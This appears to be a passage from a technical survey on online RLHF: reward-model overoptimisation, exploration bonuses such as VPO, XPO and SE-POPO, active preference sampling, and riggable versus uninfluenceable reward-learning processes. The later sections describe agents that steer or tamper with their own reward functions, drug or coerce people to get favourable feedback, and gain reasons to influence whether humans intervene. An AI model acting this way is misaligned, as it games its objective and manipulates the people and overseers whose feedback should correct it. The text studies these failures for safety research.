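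Cyclic preferences can instead make the policy oscillate. Suppose three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next 80% of the time, and all samples come from the current policy. With a fixed, uniform reference policy, the balanced mixture of the three becomes unstable when η exceeds about 5.8. If the current policy has a weight of 0.9 in the reference mixture, the threshold drops to about 2.5.

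Chen and colleagues checked these patterns on preferences built from human ratings in HelpSteer, a public dataset. They simulated 3,000 updates for 4,924 consistently ordered sets of four answers and 118 cyclic ones. On average, a larger η or a faster-moving reference policy increased concentration in the first group and oscillation in the second. The simulated learner knew the preferences exactly and concentrated on the best answer, so the concentration was not a learning error. A learner working from noisy comparisons could concentrate on the wrong answer and stop collecting the evidence that would correct it.

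### Refitting reward models in practice

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those in its training data, and training a policy to score well on it moves the policy towards such answers. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the policy's score on the fitted reward model keeps rising while people's actual satisfaction falls. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether repeatedly refitting the reward model prevents this.

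Wolf and colleagues trained a language model with 410 million parameters over four rounds. In each round, it produced pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model with seven billion parameters chose between them in place of people. A small reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs, learned from these choices, and the researchers then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated almost every version with eight random seeds and judged the policies by the large model's scores on new instructions.

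Refitting helped considerably. After one round, the large model's score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200. After four rounds, with policy training restarted from the original model each time, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between the small and large models' scores narrowed with each round, but the gains diminished after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

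The divergence figures show that this experiment was far from the conditions of the theorems. With rewards between 0 and 1, the logarithm of an answer's probability ratio can't exceed η, so an exactly optimal policy can reach a divergence of 200 only if η is at least 200. The experiment used a penalty weight of 0.0001. Inherited randomness therefore can't have guaranteed the improvement, although each new batch covered the kinds of answers that the latest policy gave.

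Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

| What the next round kept | Result |
|---|---|
| All comparisons so far | Best scores, especially at divergences of 50 to 200 |
| A fixed-size sample from all rounds | Slightly better than the latest comparisons alone |
| Only the latest comparisons | Much better than a single round |
| An average of all reward models so far | No clear gain over the latest reward model, except with larger reward models |

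The larger amount of data is the more likely explanation for the improvement from keeping all the comparisons, and Wolf and colleagues prefer it. Keeping them all also preserves the first round's judgements on the original model's answers, which would fit the idea that the reference policy supplies lasting variety. But the fixed-size sample preserved some of those judgements too and gained little.

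The starting point for each round's policy training made a large difference, and restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the last policy failed. After overoptimising again in the second round, the policy did not recover, its answers became less varied, and its average score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. With old comparisons sampled the same way, policies restarted from the original model improved every round. This agrees with the warnings about a moving reference policy, but the penalty was so weak that the starting point probably mattered more. Starting between the original and latest policies gave steady improvement on average, though the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

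The simulated labeller applied one fixed standard, so the experiment can't show how well the loop works when raters disagree or change their minds. Repeated refitting also corrects the reward model only towards the preferences of whoever supplies the comparisons. Kim and colleagues note that if the labeller's choices depart from the preferences the developer wants, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences.

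## A language model given a bonus for exploring uncertain answers

When a language model is updated greedily, a good answer that loses its first comparisons comes back only by chance. Kumar and Becker addressed this kind of trap by favouring hypotheses under which more reward is attainable. In 2024, several groups applied the idea to language models at almost the same time. Cen, Mei and colleagues credit Kumar and Becker's work as an inspiration for VPO, the method in their paper *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024). Xie, Foster and colleagues proved that online DPO can stall, and in the same paper presented exploratory preference optimization (XPO), which uses a closely related bonus.

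### From attainable reward to a loss on the policy

VPO changes how the system fits the reward model. Instead of choosing the R that makes the recorded comparisons most probable, it chooses the R that maximises

log-likelihood of R + αJ(R),

where α sets the strength of the bonus and J(R) is the highest value of the penalised objective that any policy could reach if R were true. By the formula in the last section, J(R) = (1/η) log Z.

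This objective has no maximum as it stands, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward. That is usually harmless, but here adding 5 to every reward raises J(R) by 5, so the learner could increase its bonus without limit and without learning anything. Cen and colleagues therefore require the rewards to average zero over the answers of a fixed "calibration policy", π_c. J(R) then measures how far the best attainable value exceeds the average reward of the calibration answers.

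This also removes the reward model from the problem. If π is the best policy for R, then

R(a) = (1/η)[log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + log Z].

Averaging both sides over the calibration answers makes the left side zero, which gives

J(R) = −(1/η) × average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over π_c.

The system can then train the policy directly, by maximising

log-likelihood of the comparisons under π − (α/η) × average of log π(a) over π_c.

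The first part is the usual DPO objective. The second lowers the probability of calibration answers, which moves probability towards other answers that the comparisons have not ruled out. This method does not need an explicit estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, which is very hard to compute for large neural networks. When the data are fixed, so no new comparisons will correct a mistake, Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of the bonus to steer the policy away from answers that the data barely cover.

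In the last section's example, a rare answer worth one point more than the common one lost its first comparison, and a greedy update at η = 10 cut its probability from 1% to 4.6 in 10 million. A large enough bonus reverses this update. With the reference policy as π_c, J(R) is 0.52 higher under the true ranking, while the lost comparison favours the false ranking by 1 on the logarithmic scale. The bonus multiplies the difference in J(R) by α, so it outweighs the comparison when α is above about 1.9. At α = 2, the policy gives the rare answer 99.6% of the time. If that answer loses again, the evidence against it rises to 2, which outweighs the bonus of 1.04, and the policy almost stops giving it.

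Cen and colleagues proved that, when reward is linear in d known features, VPO's regret over T rounds is at most of order exp(2C + Cη)·√(κdT), up to logarithmic factors. C limits the size of the feature weights, and κ is the largest ratio between an answer's probabilities under the calibration and reference policies. The bound is exponential in η, like the one for greedy updating, and grows as √T instead of log T, so it gives no reason to prefer the bonus.

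### Lopsided comparisons

In the rare-answer example, the two rewards are only one point apart. Larger gaps make comparisons less informative. For a gap of Δ, the better answer wins with probability σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), so by the p(1 − p) formula from the first section, the information is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)).

| Gap Δ | Better answer wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 in Δ |
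|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 226 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

When the gap between the answers and the reference is large, each extra point of gap multiplies the number of comparisons needed to tell two answers apart by about 2.7. Suppose two answers are worth 10 and 11 points more than a typical reference answer. When they are compared with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and it takes about 19 comparisons to separate this from an even split by two standard errors. When they are compared with reference answers, they win 99.995% and 99.998% of the time, and telling them apart equally well takes about 300,000 comparisons for each.

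Proofs about online RLHF usually bound the error in the predicted preferences, then convert it into an error in reward by dividing by σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)). If rewards span M points, this divisor can be as small as about exp(−M), so the number of comparisons in the bound grows exponentially with M. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this exponential factor in every earlier guarantee for online RLHF, including XPO's. They argue that it reflects a weakness in the algorithms themselves and matters most for questions with a single correct answer, where the reward gaps are large.

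Their method, SE-POPO, makes two changes. The bonus rewards a high predicted chance of beating a particular opponent instead of a high reward, and the method periodically replaces that opponent with a better one. Suppose the reference answer is worth 0 and the best answer 10. The learner may at first establish only that some answer beats the reference 90% of the time. That answer is worth 2.2 and becomes the next opponent. After four rounds like this, the opponent is worth 8.8 and the best answer beats it 77% of the time, so comparisons are informative again.

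Chen and colleagues proved that about M rounds are enough, and that the total number of comparisons grows as dM⁷/ε², up to logarithms, for an error of ε. This was the first bound for online RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model that is polynomial in the reward range. But ignoring constants, M⁷ is smaller than exp(M) only when M exceeds about 21. The proof also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that preference probabilities are linear in known features, and that developers choose a weaker KL penalty for longer training runs.

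### Bonuses that explore the wrong answers

Two papers from 2025 argued that the existing bonuses don't produce the exploration they are meant to. Li, Oh and Li (2025) proved in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that without calibration the bonus has no effect under the usual KL penalty. Adding the same constant to every reward can give J(R) any value without changing the policy, so the bonus can't favour one policy over another.

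With some other penalties, the bonus does harm. With the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's answers instead of the trained policy's, the bonus is largest when the two policies are equal, so it encourages the answers that the system already samples most. Li and colleagues' repair adds a term to the reward that depends on the reference policy and cancels this effect. In one version, the bonus lowers the average probability that the policy assigns to reference answers. They also show that the losses VPO and XPO use in practice already fit the repaired form, so the objection applies to the uncalibrated theory and not to the algorithms as implemented.

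The other objection is that most of the pairs the system compares can still miss the difference that is in doubt. In the rare-answer example, the bonus raises the rare answer's probability to 99.6%, so nearly every pair from the new policy is two copies of it. Only about one pair in 112 contains both answers, though that is far better than the greedy policy's one in 1.1 million.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) constructs a case in which VPO, which draws both answers from the current policy, has this problem for a very long time. The reference policy gives three answers equally often. One is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0, and the calibration policy mostly gives the good one. If the first pair doesn't include the good answer, the system has no evidence on how the bad answers compare with it, and the bonus leads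 the system to rate both bad answers far above the good one. It then compares the bad answers with each other, which provides no evidence on how they compare with the good one. With at least 16% probability, the policy stays half a point or more below the optimum until round ½·exp(ηM), where M is the largest reward the model allows. For M = 1 and η = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

XPO can be seen as drawing the second answer from the reference policy, which is also its calibration policy. In the rare-answer example, this raises the share of pairs that contain both answers to 99%. But a poor reference policy can make the comparisons lopsided. In Li and Yan's second case, the reference policy nearly always gives a worthless answer, and two much better answers differ by two points. Both beat the worthless answer almost every time, so the comparisons reveal little about which of the two is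 better. If the good answers are worth 10 and 8 and the reference policy gives each once in 10,000 samples, the learned policy can remain suboptimal for 10,000 rounds. However, the theorem guarantees only a 1 in 64 chance of a shortfall of at least 0.01.

Li and Yan fix this by using the latest policy as the calibration policy in each round and comparing its answers with the next policy's. The opponent then improves along with the learner, as in SE-POPO, and the pairs give information about the difference that the bonus treats as uncertain. They proved that regret grows as T^((1+η)/(1+2η)), with factors that are polynomial in all the other quantities. At η = 10 the exponent is 0.52. The result covers a finite list of separate answers to a single prompt, and the bound grows at least as fast as the square of the list's length, so it doesn't apply directly to free text.

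An experiment by Chen and colleagues also favours drawing both answers from the latest policy. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds of online DPO. When both answers came from the latest policy, the final model beat the original 91.2% of the time. When one came from the reference policy, the win rate was 89.4% and the average reward was much lower. This result qualifies the last section's case for sampling from the reference policy, which assumed rewards no more than one point apart. With larger gaps, such comparisons become uninformative once the trained policy wins almost all of them.

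### Tracking what earlier comparisons covered

VPO and XPO keep track of past comparisons only through the fit to the data. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracks them explicitly. It describes each pair of answers by a vector ψ, the difference between the two answers' features, and builds a matrix V from all past pairs, like the music player's information matrix. The bonus for a new pair is proportional to √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), which is large when ψ points in a direction that past comparisons have rarely covered.

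For example, if V starts as the identity matrix, then after 1,000 ratings with the bass boost fixed at twice the volume boost, this quantity would be about 70 times larger in the untested direction than in the tested one. For a language model, the features come from the last layer of a frozen copy of the network.

The theory behind this bonus also includes a diversity condition, which requires the expected pairs in every round to vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction. This closely resembles persistent excitation, although that comparison is an inference. Large gaps still matter because the theoretical bonus is divided by the smallest possible value of σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)). If differences can reach ten points, this division makes the bonus about 22,000 times larger. In practice, Zhang and colleagues replace this factor with a scale they estimate from past comparisons.

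Statisticians call the general problem sequential experimental design. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes each comparison by what it adds to the information matrix and notes that the choice of annotator matters as well as the choice of answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a problem-specific guarantee on the number of labels and a simple rule for choosing uncertain pairs. The rule consistently improved on existing methods in tests of reward-model accuracy.

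### What active sampling achieves in practice

Several teams have compared bonuses with iterative DPO, which explores only through the policy's own randomness. The table shows win rates in percent after three rounds. The judges and opponents differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment | Iterative DPO | XPO | VPO | Newer bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues, Zephyr 7B | 22.2 | – | 22.2 | – |
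| Chen and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 72.4 | 73.0 | – | 73.3 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 73.1 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 74.3 to 75.0 |
| Li and colleagues, Mistral | 78.4 | 79.7 | 78.6 | 79.7 to 81.0 |

The newer bonuses lead in every row where they appear, but by less than three points, and XPO and VPO sometimes only match DPO or do worse. Longer answers may also explain part of the gain on some benchmarks. Chen and colleagues note that the bonus rewards the policy for lowering the probability of sampled answers, which favours longer answers, and both XPO and SE-POPO produced slightly longer answers than DPO.

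The advantage was larger when good answers were rare. Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed about 5,000 that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. They trained on the rest, using a program to check the answers. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the DPO model solved 23.2% of the problems in at least one of 16 attempts, and the models trained with the new bonuses solved 28.2% to 29.5%. The average gain over three mathematics benchmarks was five to six points. Counting any success in 16 attempts favours varied answers, so the gain for a user who sees a single answer could be smaller.

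Another approach leaves the training loss unchanged and selects which answers to compare. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this at Google DeepMind on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. They simulated human raters with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each prompt, the system samples 16 answers from the current policy. One hundred small networks, attached to the system's reward model, each predict the chance that one answer beats another. The system then asks for a comparison of the pair on which these predictions vary most.

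This rule avoids both kinds of uninformative pair. If two answers are equivalent, all the networks predict about 50%. If one is clearly better, they all predict nearly 100%, even when they disagree about the size of the gap. Among the model's answers to a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the system rated "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." the least informative pair to compare, and "positive" and "Neutral" the most informative. Sampling 16 answers also helps find rare ones. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears among 16 samples 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.2% for two.

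With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at one million comparisons, but they got that figure by extending fitted curves well beyond the data. The tenfold saving comes from several changes, not only exploration. Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons from the original model, whereas the new method updates the policy after every 64. The new method also adds a small positive constant to each training signal, without which online training eventually collapsed. To isolate the effect of exploration, the relevant comparison is with their online version that picks two of the 16 answers at random, and the selected pairs did better than the random ones.

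Other studies report needing less preference data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, used a form of posterior sampling with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. On a summarisation task, the method needed fewer comparisons than passive online DPO or XPO to reach the same win rates. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that actively chosen pairs matched or outperformed earlier ways of building preference datasets while using one-sixth of the data.

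In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They trained four models of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO, on 10,000 examples for each of three tasks, and found that active selection gave almost no gain in win rate over random pairs. Each cycle of selection and updating took about 20 times as long with active selection. Active selection did help prevent collapse in the least stable model, Gemma-2B. With one of the judges, random pairs lowered Gemma-2B's score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with large differences between runs, while actively chosen pairs left it unchanged.

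However, they tested only one selection rule, which picks the prompts on which the policy's answers vary most, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in reward. By the formula for information, these pairs have the most predictable results, unless the reward model is wrong about them. Asghari and colleagues' rule would reject many of them. The negative result is therefore good evidence against the rule tested, but weaker evidence against choosing pairs by uncertainty in general.

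### How this fits with the case for greedy updating

The theorems of the last section show that greedy updating has logarithmic regret without a bonus, but their bound contains a factor of at least exp(η). The newer exploration methods are designed to remove such exponential factors. With all other constants set to one, exp(η)·log T falls below √T after about 200 rounds at η = 1, but only after about 340 billion at η = 10. Li and Yan cite penalty weights of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, which correspond to η between 50 and 100. At such values, the theorems guarantee little about greedy updating within any realistic number of comparisons.

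The two sets of theorems also measure success differently. Those for greedy updating compare it with the best penalised policy, whereas SE-POPO's guarantee concerns the reward itself, under a penalty that fades. Missing an excellent answer that the reference policy almost never gives can therefore count for much more by SE-POPO's measure. The greedy analysis also assumed rewards between 0 and 1, so its comparisons are never very lopsided.

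The experiments fit this division fairly well. On ordinary chat prompts, a pretrained model already produces good answers often enough for random sampling to find them, and the bonuses added a point or two. They added more on the mathematics problems that the reference model usually failed. Most of the tests of bonuses ran for only three rounds, each with a large batch of comparisons, so they are weak tests of theorems about thousands of successive updates. For most chat training, the evidence supports collecting fresh comparisons from the latest policy more strongly than adding a bonus to its loss.

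The value of exploration also depends on who sees the exploratory answers. Liu and colleagues distinguish a service that learns from its users from a company that pays annotators. In the service, every poor answer leaves a user worse off, so regret over all rounds is the right measure, and probing has the same drawback it had for the shop and the regulator. With paid annotators, the quality of the compared answers doesn't matter as long as the final model is good. Asghari and colleagues' rule suits the second case because it chooses pairs only for what they reveal, regardless of how good the answers are.

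## An agent that can choose what it will be told to want

Probes, questions and exploration bonuses all depend on the assumption that actions only reveal a fixed unknown value. This assumption can fail even if nobody's tastes change. A system that learns what people want needs a rule for turning its observations into a reward function, and its own actions may determine what it observes. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that is rewarded for admitting authorized users, whom it identifies by asking for a password. If the bot can write anything to users, it can get more reward by telling them the password when it asks for it.

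### A child with two parents to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies such rules with a small example. A child will become a banker or a doctor. The child's only decision is which parent to ask, and that parent's answer is final. If the answer is "banker", the child adopts the reward function R_B, and if it is "doctor", R_D. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the child scores 10 with R_B and 1 with R_D.

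The nature of this rule depends on what the child already believes about the parents' answers. In the table, BD means the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The other pairs also list the mother's answer first.

| Child's belief beforehand | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
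| BB, BD, DB or DD, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable, but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 1 | 0 | riggable |

A learning process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected reward function is the same for every policy. The expectation averages reward functions, not scores, so a child equally likely to end up with R_B or R_D has the expected reward function ½R_B + ½R_D. In the third row, asking the mother gives R_B and asking the father gives R_D, so the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

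A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. Formally, the probability of a reward function R after a complete history h must have the form

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum is over possible environments μ. The first factor contains no actions, and the second is ordinary Bayesian learning about the environment. In the first row of the table the parents agree, so either answer reveals the same fact.

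The second row does not fit this form. If the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain of R_B, although the father might have said either. The formula can give that certainty only if BD always leads to R_B. But if the father says "doctor", the child becomes certain of R_D, which requires BD always to lead to R_D.

More generally, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (Armstrong, 2021) explains that the process is unriggable when BD and DB are equally likely, and influenceable if either is possible. Suppose BD has a probability of 30%, DB 20%, and the other two 25% each. The mother then says "banker" 55% of the time and the father 45%, and the child can gain 0.9 points on average by asking the mother.

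### What the two properties guarantee

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because P(μ | h), averaged over the histories that a policy can produce, equals the original probability of μ, whatever the policy. The two-decision example relied on the same fact when it assumed that no experiment could change the expected value of θ² on average.

An unriggable process can still allow manipulation. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the swap lets the agent earn its reward by losing, which is far easier than winning.

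Armstrong and colleagues proved a partial converse. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same probabilities of observations and the same expected reward function after every complete history, if one may enlarge the set of possible environments. Both processes then have the same best policies. For the second row of the parent example, the existing four environments are enough, with these reward functions:

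| Parents' answers | Reward function |
|---|---|
| BB | 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D |
| BD or DB | 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D |
| DD | 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B |

If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and their reward functions average to R_B, as before. But BB now gives success as a doctor a negative weight, which neither parent asked for. The theorem also covers the chess example, so some uninfluenceable process also makes losing on purpose the best policy. An uninfluenceable reward function may therefore not be one that anybody intended.

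The two kinds of process also respond differently to extra information. Suppose the child overhears the mother recommending banking to a neighbour. If all four pairs of answers were equally likely beforehand, asking the mother now guarantees R_B while asking the father still gives even odds, so the child can rig the outcome by choosing whom to ask. If the parents always agree, overhearing one tells the child what both would say.

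Riggable processes can lead to stranger behaviour. Suppose BD is certain and asking the mother subtracts one point under either reward function.

| Action | Score under R_B | Score under R_D |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher than asking the mother under both R_B and R_D. But asking the mother leads to R_B and a score of 9, while asking the father leads to R_D and a score of 1, so the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, which means that under every reward function the process could select, every possible result of the chosen policy is worse than every possible result of some other policy.

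Rohin Shah gave a similar example in a comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. An agent can give someone heroin or ask first. If it gives the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and adopts a reward of 5 for giving and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person says no, and it adopts −1 for giving and 1 for asking. Asking is better by two points under both reward functions, but the agent gives the drug because it then gets 5, while asking would get it only 1. To Shah, the problem seemed to be that the agent knows in advance how each action will change its reward function.

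The best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. If policy A always beats policy B under every possible reward function, then for each reward function there is a pass mark that A always exceeds and B never reaches. Both policies lead to the same average reward function, so they have the same average pass mark. A scores above it on average and B below it, so B can't be the best policy.

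A theorem shows that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves averages. A riggable process may therefore work well with its actual reward functions, but its learning rule does not prevent this sacrifice if they change.

### The gridworld experiments

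Armstrong and colleagues then let agents learn policies in a four-by-three grid. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and repeated every setup 1,000 times. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 under R_B, the stethoscope is worth 1 under R_D, and each step subtracts 0.1. The agent may go straight to either object, and until it asks a parent, its reward function is an even mixture of R_B and R_D.

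A second, "counterfactual" agent treats the answer the mother would give as correct, even if it never asks her. The table's results for the standard agent use the same criterion.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent's plan | Value by its own estimate | True value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BD for certain | ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| DD for certain | take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
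| All four equally likely | ask the father, then follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| BB or DD, equally likely | ask the father, then follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already predicts the mother's answer, but its learning rule counts only answers it has heard, so it makes a pointless trip to her and back. In the second case, it predicts that either parent will say "doctor", which would leave it with at most 0.7 points. It avoids both and takes the money, which is still worth 5 under its mixed reward function before the step penalty. The process is riggable because the agent can choose not to ask. If it had to ask someone, this case would be harmless because the parents agree.

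In the third case, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. When the parents disagree, it ends up at the wrong object and scores −0.3, which cuts its average by more than half.

The experiments illustrate the definitions but do not estimate how common such behaviour is. The experimenters also chose to treat the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer were correct instead, the standard agent's plan in the third case would be right, while its plan in the first would be worth −0.5 rather than 9.5.

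In the second case the lasting error is optimistic, whereas the lasting errors in earlier sections were pessimistic. The agent expects 4.9 when the true value is −0.1, and it sees nothing that contradicts its estimate. Kumar and Becker's argument for pessimism applies only when the reward depends solely on what the controller observes, and here the true reward also depends on an answer the agent never hears.

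### Probing and steering

Two of these cases show how similar learning and manipulation can look to the agent. In both, taking the money without asking has an estimated value of 4.9.

If the parents are known to agree, asking the father adds 0.2 in step penalties. Half the time the answer is "doctor", and the agent collects a point from the stethoscope that it would otherwise have missed. This raises the average reward by 0.5, for a net gain of 0.3. The agent is probing, and the gain comes from choosing better after it hears the answer.

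If the answers are certain to be BD, asking the mother adds 0.4 in step penalties but raises the value of the money from 5 to 10, a net gain of 4.6. The agent takes the same object as before and learns nothing, because it already knew what she would say. The agent is steering, which means choosing an action for its effect on which reward function the agent will end up with.

Both depart from the action that looks best now, and a planner that works backwards from later rewards will find either one if its learning rule allows it. *Learning and manipulating learning* (Armstrong, 2020) distinguishes them by whether the agent can change the expectation of its reward function. Under an unriggable process it can't, though it may change the variance. A probe turns a 50% belief in R_B into 100% or 0%, which averages 50%, whereas asking the mother in the BD case turns it into 100% every time.

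This test detects rigging but misses the chess swap, which doesn't change the average. A stricter test is whether the answer would have been the same if the system had acted differently. When the parents disagree, the answer would have been different, even if the child doesn't know which parent will say "banker".

Kumar and Becker's reward bias resembles steering in that it favours hypotheses under which more reward is attainable. It differs in that their controller then tests the favoured hypothesis, and later observations can overturn it, whereas a child who has adopted R_B never receives evidence against it. This comparison is an inference, as is the next one, between certainty equivalence and an agent that does not steer.

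*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that should gather diamonds but starts with a reward function for rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward function, but the agent can also alter it directly. A standard agent that maximises all its future reward alters the function so that rocks and diamonds both count, then collects both. An agent that plans as if its current reward function will govern its later actions has no reason to alter it or to avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds as intended. This second agent is close to a certainty-equivalent controller, so it also gives up deliberate probing.

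### Values fixed before the first action

An assistance game seems to rule out steering, because the person's wish θ is fixed from the start. Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that an agent in such a game could still force a person to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. Jessica Taylor replied that these agents treat what the person wants as a historical fact. Paul Christiano put it more generally, saying that learning is unbiased if the agent's actions don't cause the values it learns about, for example because those values were fixed before its first action.

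Taylor's example also concerns heroin. The agent believes there is a 40% chance that a person likes it. Heroin is worth 5 to the person if they like it and −5 if they don't. The person then says whether they like it, and is right 80% of the time whether or not they received the drug. Giving the drug has an expected value of −1 and brings no extra information, so the agent doesn't give it. By the agent's own model, there is a 44% chance that the person will claim to like heroin, which would raise its belief to 73%, and a 56% chance that they will claim not to, which would lower it to 14%. Weighted by those chances, the agent's belief still averages 40%.

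Now suppose the agent plans with a second, more accurate model, in which everyone who receives heroin claims to like it. It still interprets their statements with the first model. It then expects its belief to rise to 73% if it gives the drug. The expected value of doing so becomes about 2.3, so it gives the drug. Taylor wrote that she knew of nobody who recommended learning human values this way, and Christiano found it odd to use two models.

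Armstrong answered that he meant a different case, in which the agent assumes that people are always rational. If it sees someone ask for more heroin after a forced dose, it can conclude that they like heroin when it is forced on them. That preference could have been fixed all along, so Christiano's condition holds, but the result is still terrible. Armstrong agreed that learning would be unbiased if the agent could not causally affect the values, but thought most proposals failed to achieve this.

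Christiano's argument is sound for an agent that uses one model both to predict people and to interpret them, but that model is hard to get right. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from data how likely people are to react in each way given what they want. Designers have to specify this. The usual assumption that people behave roughly rationally may also fail once the agent has tampered with the feedback. Finally, the argument requires that people have a fixed value for the agent to learn, and they may not have one if their preferences really change, as in the cases that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

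### What the agent would have been told

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to base the reward function on what would have happened under a fixed default policy, which makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent told to maximise the reward function that was in an envelope an hour ago can't affect which function that was. If it is told to maximise the function that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. If it is told to maximise the function that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, it can still write in the envelope, but this no longer changes its goal.

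For a default policy π, the rule is

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h),

where the sum is over the histories that π could produce in environment μ. The agent may follow any policy it likes, but only π counts in choosing the reward function. If the child's default is to ask the mother, her answer decides the career in every case. Asking the father is then useful only as evidence of what she would say. It is as good as asking her if the parents always agree, and worthless if their answers are independent.

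The remedy depends on a good default policy. Everitt and colleagues want one that influences the feedback as little as possible, but someone still has to choose it, and the choice between the mother and the father changes the outcome whenever they disagree. The agent must also predict events that never happen. It can learn to do this if the causes of people's feedback are stable and work the same way under both policies, though the calculation may take a lot of computation.

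A more serious drawback is that the agent may ignore real corrections when a user objects to one of its actions that the default policy would never have taken. Repeated inverse reinforcement learning relies on this kind of feedback.

Being uninfluenceable also doesn't ensure that the agent learns the right thing or treats people well. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an agent meets two guards, one of whom always lies, and wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. If the agent asks a guard at random and believes the answer, it is using a proper learning process, even though the guard may be lying. If it first finds out which guard is truthful, and commits to an answer only when certain, the process is riggable. When death is easier to provide and the truthful guard seems likely to say "cake", the agent can avoid becoming certain.

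A reader's comment on the same post describes an agent whose reward function is always the amount its teacher smiles. The agent can't change this function, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Everitt and colleagues say that even with a good reward function, an agent seeking more information might interrogate the user by force.

Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent's behaviour affects whether they step in and what they change. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent plans for what it may learn about its reward function but ignores the possibility that people will replace the learning process. It would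 then have no reason to prevent the replacement, and people could switch to a simpler process if the original caused trouble.

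## A recommender that changes the tastes it measures

A recommender can change the minds of the people it learns from, whereas the child's choice of which parent to ask determined which reward function it adopted but didn't change either parent's mind. If a video service keeps offering someone cookery programmes and they grow to like them, the service records a rising interest in cookery and offers more. The person's taste is then part of the system being controlled, like the temperature of a heated room.

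### Persistence or influence

Suppose x is a user's opinion on some issue and u is the position of the recommended item on the same scale. From one day to the next, the opinion changes according to

x′ = ax + bu + (1 − a − b)x₀ + noise.

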